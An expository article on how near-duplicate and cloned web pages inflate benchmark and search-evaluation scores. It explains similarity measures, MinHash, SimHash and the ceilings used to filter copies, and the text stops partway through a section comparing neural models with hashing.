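# Near-duplicate web pages in benchmarks and the similarity ceilings used to filter them

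## How copied web pages enter a benchmark and raise its scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI models or search systems. Many benchmarks test whether a model can write from sources. The model receives a topic or question and a set of web pages, then writes a text. A program compares that text with a *reference text*, which the benchmark's builders treat as correct. *Source pages* are the web pages that the model receives or finds as material for its answer. Builders often take their reference texts from Wikipedia, whose articles are plentiful, free to reuse and fairly uniform in style.

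WikiSum, a dataset from Google Brain, is an early and very large example. Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) built it from about 2.3 million English Wikipedia articles, as described in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. For each article, they collected the web pages it cites and the pages Google returned for its section titles. The model had to write the article's opening section from these pages. The Wikipedia article itself was often among the top search results, and other websites had republished its text. A model given the reference text among its sources can copy it and score well without selecting or condensing anything.

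To filter out copies, benchmark builders give each source page a *similarity score*, usually from 0 to 1, that measures how closely it matches the reference text. They discard pages that score above a chosen *ceiling*. How many copies the filter must catch depends on how common they are and how many points each missed copy adds to a benchmark score.

### What counts as a copy

Two texts are *exact duplicates* if they are identical apart from formatting. *Near-duplicates* have no universal definition, according to *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021). Strict definitions admit only pages that differ in details such as timestamps, visitor counts or session numbers. Bernstein and Zobel, who work on information retrieval (the study of search systems), proposed a looser definition, which counts two pages as near-duplicates if they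 are *content-equivalent*. This means that a user could extract the same information from either page for all reasonable queries. Two versions of a Wikipedia article that differ only in small edits outside the content meet this definition.

The definition suits benchmarks because the presence of the answer spoils a task, whatever menu or advertisement surrounds it. It is also awkward to automate, since pages with similar wording don't always contain the same information. In *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) found big clusters of pages from Tucows, a directory of downloadable software, in a crawl of 150 million pages. The pages in a cluster were very similar except for the name of the program on offer, which is what a visitor cares about. Conversely, two sites can carry the same article inside different navigation bars, which lowers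 the similarity of the pages. Human judges apply the definition fairly well. When two assessors labelled 100 pairs of pages for Fröbe and colleagues, they disagreed on 11 and settled all 11 by discussion.

A *clone* is a source page that copies all or a substantial part of the reference text. A page can be a clone without being a near-duplicate of the whole Wikipedia article. For example, if the reference text is the opening paragraphs of an article about a town, a travel page that pastes in those paragraphs and adds three screens of hotel listings is a clone because it contains the full answer.

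### Three routes to the model

*Contamination* occurs when a model has access to test content that makes its score overstate its ability. The model can get a copy of the reference text from the pages it is given, its training data, or live search.

Supplied pages come from a search engine, as in WikiSum, or from a *web crawl*, a stored collection of pages that a program has gathered. Later datasets such as AQuaMuSe draw their source pages from Common Crawl, the best-known public crawl. Because the builder controls which pages the model sees, the builder can remove a clone before anyone runs the test.

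A benchmark's builder cannot control what models were trained on. Developers train language models on web crawls that contain both Wikipedia and the sites that copy it, so a model may be able to produce the reference text, or the answer to a question, without seeing a source page. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used *CMASS*, a suite of 423 questions for search agents (models that look for pages themselves before they answer), to measure how much current models can do from memory. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 89.7% of the questions from HotpotQA, an established question-answering benchmark, without any tools and 94.6% with search. On questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require longer chains of evidence, it answered 52.5% from memory and 85.0% with search. The pages therefore add only about five points on HotpotQA, and a builder who cleans only the pages addresses a small part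 of what produces the score. These results do not prove that the model had memorised test items, since a well-known fact appears in thousands of places.

An agent with access to the live web can also find a clone or a page that lists the answers during the test. Pages and rankings change from day to day, and commercial search services do not disclose how they choose results, so nobody can inspect in advance what the agent will see. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoided this by giving every agent the same fixed collection of 553 million documents.

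### How common the copies are

*Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct count of copied Wikipedia text. It compared 4.2 million English Wikipedia articles with a 10% sample of Common Crawl, about 591 million pages from 1.4 million websites. A program computed short codes for passages, designed so that similar passages tend to get the same code, and used them to pick candidate pairs. It then aligned the two texts in each pair and marked the text they shared. It found 1.6 million cases of reuse on 4,898 websites.

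A "case" is a pair of matching passages, one in an article and one on a page, so a single page can account for many cases. Only about 15,000 pages, roughly one in 40,000 of the sample, had a match, but about a million articles, close to a quarter of the total, matched something in the sample. Some of these articles probably matched only because Wikipedia has long series of formulaic articles, such as those on Polish villages, and a copy of one will match many others in the series. However, the search for candidates recovered only 66% of the known cases in a test, so the program must also have missed many.

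The content of these pages matters more for a benchmark than their number. In nearly all cases, the copied text made up more than 90% of the page's main content. The word "Wikipedia" did not appear on 94% of the pages, so a benchmark builder who searched for the name or blocked Wikipedia's own address would miss almost all of them. Alshomary and colleagues presumed that the other sites had copied Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's editors police copying in the opposite direction, but they did not check each case. The direction of copying does not affect the score, because the page contains the reference text either way.

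Most of the copying is done for money. With a few exceptions, such as the United Nations' site, the websites in the 2018 study carried advertisements. Ardi and Heidemann (2014), in *Web-scale Content Reuse Detection (extended)*, had found the same pattern in a Common Crawl collection from 2009 and 2010. They identified 40 sites that reused Wikipedia, 86% of them for commercial benefit. Some placed advertising around the text, and others used it to fill link farms, which are networks of pages built to raise a site's search ranking. Their method relied on paragraphs that matched character for character, which may partly explain why they found so few sites.

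Researchers usually say that about 30% of web pages are near-duplicates, counting every kind. The figure comes from Fetterly and colleagues, who downloaded the same 150 million pages every week for eleven weeks from November 2002. They found that 29.2% of pages were near-duplicates and 22.2% were virtually identical to another page, and that a pair of near-duplicates was very likely to remain one ten weeks later. An earlier study by Broder and others, on 30 million pages in 1997, had found that roughly a third were near-duplicates.

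The 29.2% leaves out one page in each cluster, which counts as the original. If every page with at least one close relative counts, the share in the same data rises to 38% (57.3 million of 150.8 million pages). The most useful recent figure to compare with this comes from ClimbMix, the collection of 553 million web-derived documents behind CMASS. There, 39.60% of documents have at least one duplicate, and exact copies account for only 3.04%. The 38% and 39.60% are close partly by luck, because the two studies detected near-duplicates differently. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted two documents as near-duplicates if they shared at least 70% of their distinct five-word sequences, whereas the 2002 method caught almost 90% of pairs at 95% similarity and only 2.6% of pairs at 80%. ClimbMix also contains only documents that its makers had selected for quality. Still, copies remain common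 despite the growth of the web and two decades of clean-up by search engines.

Reports on training data give much higher percentages, but these measure how much deduplication removed. In *FLUX* (2026), a data pipeline for training language models, deduplication removed about 34% of the text in two Common Crawl collections from late 2025. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, removing exact duplicates alone eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, shrank by 86% in the same kind of step, from 786 million extracted texts to 111 million. Much of this repetition comes from pooling many crawls, because a crawler that returns to an unchanged page stores it again. A benchmark builder who draws source pages from several crawls also gets these repeats, and may remove one capture of a cloned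 page but leave another in.

The largest clusters of duplicates are mostly harmless, because no one would write an encyclopedia article from the pages in them. In ClimbMix, the most frequent exact duplicate, with 6,377 copies, is the empty shell of a widget from a research portal. Others contain only the text "Cats" or "emergency plumber". Pornography and 201,869 near-identical storefronts of a health-food retailer were near the top of the 2002 list. The documents that threaten a benchmark are those with one or two near-duplicates, and these are typical. Among the affected documents in ClimbMix, the median number of duplicates is one.

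None of these percentages gives the chance that a particular benchmark item contains a clone. Pages are chosen for a benchmark because they resemble its topic, which favors copies of the Wikipedia article on that topic. One page in 40,000 is a clone when pages are drawn at random, but the rate can be orders of magnitude higher among the pages a search engine returns for an article's title.

### How an overlap score rewards copying

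Written answers are usually scored with the ROUGE family of metrics, which count the words or word sequences that an output shares with the reference text. The simplest, ROUGE-1 recall, is the percentage of the reference text's words that also occur in the output. It is also called unigram recall, since a single word is a *unigram* and a run of *n* consecutive words is an *n-gram*. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its F1 version combines recall with precision, the share of the output's words that belong to the series, so that a model cannot raise its score just by writing a very long answer.

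For example, a reference text might read "The lighthouse opened in 1887 and guided ships past the reef until 1962." A model with a clone of this text among its source pages can copy the sentence word for word. A second model, working from a local history and a shipping register, writes "From 1887 to 1962 the beacon kept vessels off the rocks." A third copies the clone carelessly and changes 1887 to 1878.

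| Output | Reference words matched | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the clone | 13 of 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy with the wrong year | 12 of 13 | 92 | 92 |
| Honest paraphrase | 4 of 13 | 31 | 17 |

The paraphrase shares only the two dates and two uses of "the" with the reference text. It states the same facts as the copy but scores less than a third as high, while the copy with a false date loses eight points. The gap narrows somewhat in longer texts, because any two passages on one subject share names and common words, but the three outputs tend to stay in the same order. Once a copied page is available, a model's skill in finding and weighing evidence barely affects its score.

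Liu and colleagues computed the percentage of words in each WikiSum reference text that also occur in its source pages. They noted that a copy of the reference text among those pages would raise the figure to 100%. The average was 59.2% for WikiSum, compared with 76.1% and 78.7% for two older datasets in which models summarise a single news text. By this measure, models could copy less of the reference text directly from the sources in WikiSum than in the older datasets.

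### What overlapping text was worth in WikiSum

An experiment in the same work gives some idea of how many points copied pages can add to a score. The source pages for one article could run to hundreds of thousands of words, far more than the models of 2018 could process, so Liu and colleagues worked in two stages. They first ranked all the paragraphs and kept the first 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the ranked text. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then wrote the article's opening section from those tokens.

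The ordinary selection method, tf-idf, ranked a paragraph by how often it contained the words of the article's title, with more weight on rare words. For comparison they built a selector that they called "cheating", since it consulted the answer. It ranked each paragraph *p* by the share of the two-word sequences in the reference text *a* that the paragraph also contained:

d(p, a) = |bigrams(p) ∩ bigrams(a)| / |bigrams(a)|

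The same type of model, at the same input length, reached a ROUGE-L F1 of 34.2 with tf-idf and 59.3 with the cheating selector. That 25-point difference is much larger than the gain from better engineering. Under ordinary selection, several new network designs, the best of which read 7,500 tokens instead of 500, raised the score by 4.6 points, to 38.8.

This experiment only approximates the effect of a clone, and could overstate or understate it. Liu and colleagues had already removed clones from the search results, so the cheating selector could choose only from what remained. Some of the text it chose was legitimate, such as paragraphs from cited sources whose facts and phrases Wikipedia's editors had used. The 25 points therefore combine the effect of giving the model more relevant facts with the effect of giving it more wording to reuse, and the experiment did not separate the two. A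 real clone would help more, since it contains the whole text in order, and could raise the score towards 100. But it would help only on items where a clone occurs and the selection step picks it, while the cheating selector worked on every item.

A few clones can raise a benchmark score substantially. If a model averages 34.2 and one item in ten contains a clone that it copies perfectly, its average rises to about 40.8, a larger gain than the best network design produced. A leaderboard on such a benchmark would rank a model that is good at copying above one that is better at writing. The 34.2 and the 59.3 come from small networks trained only for this task, and current models would start from a different baseline. But the scoring formula has not changed, and it gives full marks for a copy whatever model produces it.

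### Repeated pages in search evaluation

Search engine evaluators met the problem earlier and measured it more directly. In their standard method, assessors read one page at a time and mark whether it is relevant to a query. Because they judge each page separately, a system that returns five copies of a good article gets credit for five relevant results. Bernstein and Zobel proposed counting an otherwise relevant page as irrelevant if a near-duplicate appears higher in the results.

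The usual score at the time was mean average precision. For each query, the evaluator goes down the ranking and notes, at each relevant page, what share of the pages so far is relevant. The average of those shares over all the relevant pages is the query's average precision, and the mean over all queries is the system's score. Suppose a system returns three copies of one relevant article and then a different relevant page, and nothing else is relevant. If every copy counts as relevant, the average precision is a perfect 1.0. If only the first copy counts, the shares are 1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, and the average precision drops to 0.75.

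Bernstein and Zobel applied their correction to the systems in the 2004 Terabyte track of TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations in the United States. Fröbe and colleagues report in a 2021 paper that scores fell by 20% on average. They also describe an extreme case from a later track that used ClueWeb09, a web crawl made for research. Assessors had marked 47 pages as relevant to topic 194, and 40 of these were near-duplicates of a single Wikipedia article. A system that returned only those 40 would have found 85% of the relevant pages, but its user would have received nearly the same content in each one.

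Duplicates inflate some systems' scores more than others, so they also distort the rankings. In *The Effect of Content-Equivalent Near-Duplicates on the Evaluation of Search Engines*, Fröbe, Bittner and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis across all the TREC Terabyte, Web and Core tracks and measured what happened to a system that had filtered out duplicates on its own. In the worst case, uncorrected scoring lowered such a system by between 8 and 53 ranks, depending on the track, even though users would want duplicates removed. The researchers add that the original warning, by then some fifteen years old, had not changed practice in the field.

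In a ClueWeb09 study that the 2021 paper summarises, near-duplicates in the training data also made ranking models less effective. When the experimenters varied the number of Wikipedia copies, the models could learn to rank near-duplicates higher.

Discarding copies is not always right, though. A second copy gives the user nothing new, but an agent that finds only that copy has still found the evidence. If assessors had marked only the first copy, a strict list would count the second as a miss. For CMASS, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore extended each judgement to the page's exact duplicates, and to near-duplicates that repeat the supporting quotation word for word or that a further check confirmed. This added 2,719 question-page pairs, or 6.7% of the final list.

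### Near-duplicate questions in training data

Test questions can leak as well as answers. Around 2020, researchers trained most neural search models on MS MARCO, a set of 367,013 real queries with relevant pages, and on ORCAS, a later addition of some 10 million more. They then tested the models on older and much smaller collections such as Robust04, which has 250 queries over newspaper and government texts. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) looked for test queries that closely matched training queries. They compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and had people check the best matches. They confirmed a near-duplicate among the training queries for 172 of the 250 Robust04 queries, or 69%. In two other test collections, the shares were 74% and 76%.

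To find out whether this mattered, they trained five kinds of search model on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. One version of each set included a fixed number of examples from the leaked queries, and another included none. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results. The effects were mostly small and statistically insignificant, and leaked queries lowered some scores while raising others. On the newest test collection, they raised the score of monoT5, the strongest of the five models, from 0.417 to 0.448. On Robust04, they lowered it slightly, from 0.461 to 0.457, perhaps because the training pages were decades newer than the test documents.

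The effect also shrank as the leaked examples became a smaller share of the training set, which is reassuring because that share is tiny under real conditions. For Robust04, the automatic search found 3,960 candidate queries among more than 10 million, about 0.04%. Yet leakage could still reverse the order of two systems if only one had trained on the leaked queries. On Robust04, a model called KNRM scored 0.194 without leakage and 0.214 with it, passing Duet, which scored 0.201 without leakage. That gain was one of the few that were statistically significant, but a gain that was not significant could also change the order. On one of the other two collections, monoBERT rose from 0.402 to 0.407 with leakage, passing PACRR, which scored 0.406 without it.

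This finding is weak evidence about the effect of clones. The leaked queries came with relevant pages from a different collection, and the model still had to rank documents it had never seen. A clone gives the model, during the test, the same text that the scoring program will compare, and no amount of other data dilutes it. Separate evidence addresses whether training on complete test items inflates scores more than these leaked queries did.

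The 2022 paper also describes a word-based filter that failed to keep training and test questions apart. The makers of ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for long answers, had used tf-idf to remove redundant questions between the two sets. Later researchers found that 81% of the test questions were paraphrases of training questions. The filter compared words, so it missed questions that asked the same thing in different words.

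## Measuring how similar two pages are

A similarity score depends on choices a benchmark's builder makes before applying any formula. A program must strip the code from the web page, put both texts into a common form, and compare either whole pages or pieces of them. When there are millions of pages, it needs a quick way to find the pairs worth comparing. The same clone can score 1.0 under one set of choices and 0.1 under another, so a ceiling of 0.5 means little until the builder has fixed those choices.

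### Extracting the text

Most web pages with an article also contain menus, advertisements and links to other pages. A full-text extractor removes the HTML code and keeps all the words. A main-content extractor tries to keep only the article, usually by using rules about the page's layout and the density of its text.

Fröbe and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2021 study. They used canonical URLs, the addresses that site owners put in a page's code to mark its preferred version, to find pairs of pages that probably had the same content. They drew 186,819 pairs from 5,000 groups of ClueWeb pages with the same canonical URL. They extracted each page's full text with JSoup, and its main content separately with Boilerpipe, Trafilatura, Justext and Jericho. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 based on the eight-word sequences that the two texts shared.

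The scores depended heavily on the extractor. With the full text, about 16% of the pairs scored exactly 1, and Justext and Jericho produced nearly the same scores as the full text. With Trafilatura, 39% of the pairs scored 1, and with Boilerpipe 55% did, presumably because many pairs differed only in what surrounded the article. But Trafilatura and Boilerpipe also gave about a quarter of the pairs a score of 0, which almost never happened with the other three.

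Two assessors then labelled 900 pairs by hand. Their agreement on the 100 pairs mentioned earlier gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 900 pairs, 500 were spread evenly across the whole range of scores. In this sample, every pair with a full-text score of 1 was a true near-duplicate, so the precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real) was 1.0. Justext's precision was also 1.0 at a score of 1, and stayed there for all scores of 0.9 and above. Boilerpipe had better recall (the share of real near-duplicates that a method flags), reaching 0.5 even when only identical texts counted. But Boilerpipe and Trafilatura made mistakes at scores of 1 and 0, where the other methods made almost none.

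The other 400 pairs were those where the similarity score based on a main-content extractor differed most from the full-text score. The full-text score was right in almost every case. When similar pages received a low score from the extracted text, the extractor had often picked out the wrong part of the page. Because the sample was selected to contain the worst failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often they happen. Such failures are a serious problem for a benchmark because if the extractor drops the article from a clone, the clone scores near 0 and passes the filter.

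Newer extractors still lose some content and keep some boilerplate. *WCXB* (2026), a test of extraction on several types of page, measured how many required snippets of content each tool kept and how much boilerplate it let through. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the required snippets. Resiliparse, a common choice for training data, kept 74.5% but let through 22.8% of the boilerplate. Goose3 let through only 2.4% but lost half the content. MinerU-HTML uses a trained model instead of hand-written rules, and the size of its lead over Trafilatura differs between reports. *AICC* (2025), which describes a web collection built with MinerU-HTML, reports a score of 0.82 for it on one benchmark, against 0.64 for Trafilatura. On *WCXB*, which uses a different scoring formula, the scores are 0.83 and 0.79.

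The choice of extractor affects every later step. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same Common Crawl pages through three extractors, applied identical filtering and deduplication, and found that different pages survived for each.

### Normalising the text

Normalisation removes differences that no reader would care about. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder et al., 1997) ignored formatting, HTML commands and capital letters. *RefinedGAW* also standardised numbers and spacing, and removed punctuation and accents, for its comparisons with other datasets. Without such steps, a test for identical text is very strict. Even a changed date or footer makes two copies of a page count as different.

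Each step can also create false matches. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of deleting all spaces, which makes a sentence about a plane ready to "touch down" share a string of letters with one about a quarterback's "touchdown". The chapter therefore recommends reducing each run of spaces to a single one. Replacing every digit with the same symbol causes a bigger problem for encyclopedia text. A clone with a wrong year then counts as a perfect copy, which is what the builder wants, but two formulaic articles about different towns also score as more similar, because they differ mainly in their populations and distances.

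Fröbe and colleagues removed stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "guided" matches "guides". This makes a score less sensitive to small grammatical edits. An eight-word sequence also covers a longer stretch of the original sentence, and an edit anywhere in that stretch can break the match.

### Choosing the unit

Comparing whole pages is simplest, but it can miss a page that copies a reference text and contains much else. For *Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited*, Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse labelled 456 pairs of pages from news sites, with a separate category for pairs in which one article contained the other. Among the pairs of news stories, they found 42 duplicates and 10 cases of containment.

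Repeated passages can also survive a page-level check. *OBELICS* (2023), a collection of 141 million web documents with text and images, first removed near-duplicate pages. It later removed identical paragraphs within each website, which eliminated about 15% of the remaining text. Most of that text was probably harmless, since this step was meant to remove generic phrases at the ends of pages.

Alshomary and colleagues therefore compared passages and scored each article–page pair by its best-matching ones. To align the most promising pairs, their program found exact three-word matches, joined nearby matches into longer spans, and kept the spans that were similar enough overall. Unlike a single score for the whole page, this shows the benchmark builder which part of the page is a copy.

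The smallest unit commonly compared is the sentence. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) matched sentences in English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with sentences in reports from 15 foreign agencies. Only 4.4% of the matches were one-to-one. In the rest, a sentence on at least one side matched several on the other, because journalists merge, split and summarise what they take. Looking for a single match for each sentence would misjudge much of this reuse. Sentences also match by accident more easily than passages do. For example, many articles about towns contain almost the same sentence about land area.

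For a reference text of one or two paragraphs, a reasonable compromise is to slide a window of that length across the page and keep the highest similarity score. A window this long avoids most accidental matches, and text elsewhere on the page does not lower the score of a copy inside the window.

### The formulas

Several measures begin by turning each text into its set of n-grams, which many papers call shingles. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of n-grams that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either:

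J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*Containment* divides the same overlap by the size of one text only, as WikiSum's "cheating" selector did with two-word sequences. If A is the reference text and B is the source page, it is the share of the reference text's n-grams that the page contains:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

*Finding near-duplicate documents*, a set of Princeton University lecture notes, defines both containment and Jaccard similarity. The two measures can give very different scores for copied text. If a website copies a 200-word reference text into a 2,000-word page, the reference text has 196 five-word sequences and the page has 1,996. If no sequence repeats within either text, all 196 occur in both, so containment is 196/196 = 1, while Jaccard similarity is 196/1,996, or about 0.1. A filter based on Jaccard similarity would treat the page as almost unrelated to the reference text, although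 a model could copy the whole answer from it.

The *TF-IDF cosine* ignores word order. It gives each word t in a text d a weight that rises with its frequency in that text, tf(t, d), and falls with the number of documents that contain it, df(t), out of N in the collection:

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

It then treats the weights as the coordinates of an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

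cos(A, B) = Σ w(t, A) w(t, B) / ( √Σ w(t, A)² × √Σ w(t, B)² )

The table shows the three measures applied to the 200-word text and some altered copies. The first two measures use five-word sequences. To keep the arithmetic simple, the values are calculated as if no word repeats and all words carry the same weight.

| What the page contains | Jaccard | Containment | TF-IDF cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
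| The exact copy within 2,000 words | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| The copy alone, with every twentieth word changed | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| The copy alone, with its ten sentences in a new order | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Adding text to a page does not lower containment, but scattered word changes lower it quickly because each changed word breaks five sequences. Added text does lower the TF-IDF cosine, while changed words barely affect it and word order does not affect it at all. On a real page, the added text would share some words with the reference text, so the cosine would be higher than 0.32. None of the three measures works well on a thorough paraphrase. The earlier example sentence about the lighthouse and its paraphrase have no two consecutive words in common, so both n-gram measures give exactly 0 for sequences of two or more words.

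*Embedding cosine* is meant for such cases. It is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score can stay high even when every word changes, because the model has learned that "ships" and "vessels" appear in similar contexts. Added text is still a problem because one embedding has to represent the whole page. Many models also process only the beginning of a long text. The duplicate-detection model trained in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) takes at most 512 tokens, so a copy pasted in halfway down a 2,000-word page would fall outside its input.

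The length of the n-grams also affects the result. *Finding Similar Items* advises making them long enough that any given one is unlikely to appear in any given document. Otherwise a long page will contain many of the reference text's n-grams by chance. The chapter suggests five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Among recent projects, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, uses three words, *RefinedGAW* uses five, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that uses seven characters. Longer sequences produce fewer accidental matches, but a small edit breaks more of them. In the second row of the table, containment would be 0.85 with three-word sequences and 0.59 with eight-word ones.

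A builder can also give n-grams different weights, which reduces the influence of boilerplate without having to cut it out. Weighted Jaccard similarity adds up the smaller of the two weights for every phrase u and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

J_w = Σ min(W₁(u), W₂(u)) / Σ max(W₁(u), W₂(u))

An earlier method, SpotSigs, used only the phrases that follow a stop word, because running prose has many stop words and menus have few. When Alonso and colleagues applied it to a broad collection of news pages, it marked many pages as duplicates even though they shared only a site's navigation text. To fix this, the researchers counted how many documents contained each phrase. Only about 1% of phrases occurred in more than 42 documents, and giving such phrases less weight, or ignoring them, produced significantly better results than SpotSigs.

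Containment is the best starting point for a clone filter, and the full text of the page is the safer input for it. Menus around a copied article don't lower its containment, so removing them gains little, and an extractor that loses the article removes the text that would have matched. Menus do lower a clone's score under Jaccard similarity or either cosine, so a builder using those measures has to risk extraction errors or use windows.

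### When there are too many pairs to compare

A builder who has collected 50 source pages for each reference text can calculate the containment of all 50 directly. Searching an entire crawl needs shortcuts. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, estimates that comparing every pair in a million documents would take five days at a million comparisons per second, and that ten million documents would take more than a year. Comparing every article with every web page in the 2018 Wikipedia reuse study would require about 2.5 quadrillion comparisons, or almost 80 years at the same speed.

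The usual shortcut is *MinHash*. It uses a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program applies the function to every n-gram in each text and keeps the smallest result for each text. The probability that these two minimum values are equal is the Jaccard similarity of the two texts.

The reason is that when the n-grams of both texts are pooled, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the n-gram with the smallest number occurs in both texts, it is the minimum of both, and the two values agree. Otherwise, the text without it has a larger minimum, and the values differ. So the probability of agreement is the share of the pool that occurs in both texts, which is the Jaccard similarity. If the pool has eight n-grams and three are in both texts, the probability is 3/8.

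Comparing one minimum from each text shows only whether the two match, so the program repeats the process with many hash functions and stores each text's minima as its signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J, with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k) for k hash functions. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 64 functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

Signatures make each comparison cheap, but there are still too many comparisons. The second step, *banding*, cuts each signature into b bands of r values. The program puts texts with an identical band into the same group, and only texts that share at least one group become a candidate pair. This is a form of *locality-sensitive hashing*, a family of methods that send similar items to the same group. If two texts have Jaccard similarity s, all r values in a given band agree with probability s^r. The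 probability that at least one of the b bands agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec calculates this for a signature of 100 values split into 20 bands of 5. For a similarity of s = 0.8, a given band agrees with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and none of the 20 bands agrees with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004. The table also includes the clone in the 2,000-word page.

| Jaccard similarity s | One band agrees | At least one of 20 bands agrees |
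|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the clone in a long page) | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.470 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.9996 |

The probability that a pair becomes a candidate rises most steeply around a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), here about 0.55. Pairs well above that value almost always become candidates, and pairs well below it almost never do. The clone in the long page would become a candidate about once in 5,000 tries, so a builder who calculates exact containment for every candidate would still almost always miss it.

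Cutting the page into overlapping windows solves most of this problem. If 200-word windows start every 100 words, at least one contains 150 or more consecutive words of the copy. That window's Jaccard similarity with the reference text is then at least 0.59, and banding catches it with a probability of at least 78%. More bands or more closely spaced windows would raise that probability but require more computation.

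Banding also lets through pairs that are not very similar. *RefinedGAW* uses 14 bands of 8 values, which catches 92% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 but also 21% at 0.6 and 5% at 0.5. Since a crawl contains far more moderately similar pairs than very similar ones, even these lower rates produce many false candidates. *RefinedGAW* calculated the exact similarity of 53,490 candidate pairs and found that only 19% to 67% reached 0.8, depending on which datasets were compared. Candidate counts are therefore a poor measure of how many near-duplicates a collection has. *Olmo 3* and *Beam Model Technical Report* describe pipelines that check the exact Jaccard similarity before they accept a match. As the Beam report points out, this check removes false matches but cannot recover pairs that the search missed.

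### SimHash

*SimHash* condenses a document into a short fingerprint. In the version that Princeton University teaches, the program assigns each word a fixed random list of +1s and −1s, with 64 values for a 64-bit fingerprint. It multiplies each word's list by the word's frequency in the document, then adds the lists together position by position. Each positive total becomes a 1 in the fingerprint, and every other total becomes a 0. Changing a few words rarely shifts a total far enough to flip its sign, so similar documents get similar fingerprints. The number of positions at which two fingerprints differ is their Hamming distance.

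*Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, by Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, applied the method to several billion pages at Google. CopyCat, the software behind the ClueWeb study, follows the paper's recommended settings of 64-bit fingerprints and a limit of 3 differing bits for near-duplicates. A program can find such pairs easily by cutting each fingerprint into four blocks. If two fingerprints differ in at most 3 bits, at least one block must be identical, so the program only has to look up matching blocks.

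The 3-bit limit is very strict. On average, the share of differing bits equals the angle between the two documents' word-frequency vectors divided by 180 degrees. Three bits out of 64 correspond to an angle of about 8 degrees, or a cosine of 0.99. This suits a crawler designed to skip pages that differ only in their advertisements. The 2,000-word page containing the clone has a cosine of about 0.32 with the reference text, so their fingerprints would differ in about 25 bits. SimHash can find copies of entire pages, but to find copied passages, a builder has to apply it to individual passages.

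### What the search misses

Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, measured how many near-duplicates fast methods miss. They compared all the signatures in a sample of three million Common Crawl pages, which took five days, and used the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 as the standard. IBM's Data Prep Kit, which uses MinHash with banding, found 92% of these near-duplicates in two hours. A search through rare n-grams found 82%, and Milvus, a similarity-search database, found 67% or 76%, depending on how many candidates it examined. Two versions of a standard graph index, which links each document to its closest neighbours, found 51% and 61%.

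FOLD, the researchers' own system, improves on the graph index. On collections of 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that the IBM software found, at up to eight times the speed. But the IBM software misses some near-duplicates, so the share of all near-duplicates that FOLD found would be somewhat lower.

Recall was much worse in the Wikipedia reuse study, where the researchers wanted to find edited passages as well as near-identical pages. Alshomary and colleagues tested two hashing methods on 1,000 long articles, which they had already compared with all the other articles using a slower alignment program. The first method, based on random projections like SimHash, kept only 32% of the reuse that the alignment program had found. The second, in which a neural network learns the hash codes from the texts, kept 73%. About one in 2,200 of the second method's candidates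 was a real case of reuse, compared with one in 100,000 for random projections.

Ranking by TF-IDF cosine then shortened the candidate list. On its own, the ranking kept 87% of the real cases in each article's top 1,000 results. Combined with the learned codes, it gave the 66% recall mentioned earlier. The true recall must be lower for the kind of text tested, because the slow program also misses some reuse. Recall may be higher for outright clones, because the test used reuse within Wikipedia, which is mostly between formulaic articles.

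These losses matter less to a builder who first uses a search engine or a crawl index to collect a few dozen source pages per topic, then has a program compare all of them exactly. Any copy that the initial search misses never reaches the model. The losses matter most when the builder wants to remove every copy from a collection that the model can search freely.

### Neural models against hashing

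N-gram hashing, like the word-based filter that failed on ELI5, can only find pairs that share wording. To measure how many duplicates this misses, Silcock and colleagues built a test set from American newspapers, which used to print the same agency stories with local cuts and changes. Because papers printed each story within a day or two, assistants could find all the copies by reading every front page from a given day. The full dataset has 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers and 122,876 pairs of duplicates.

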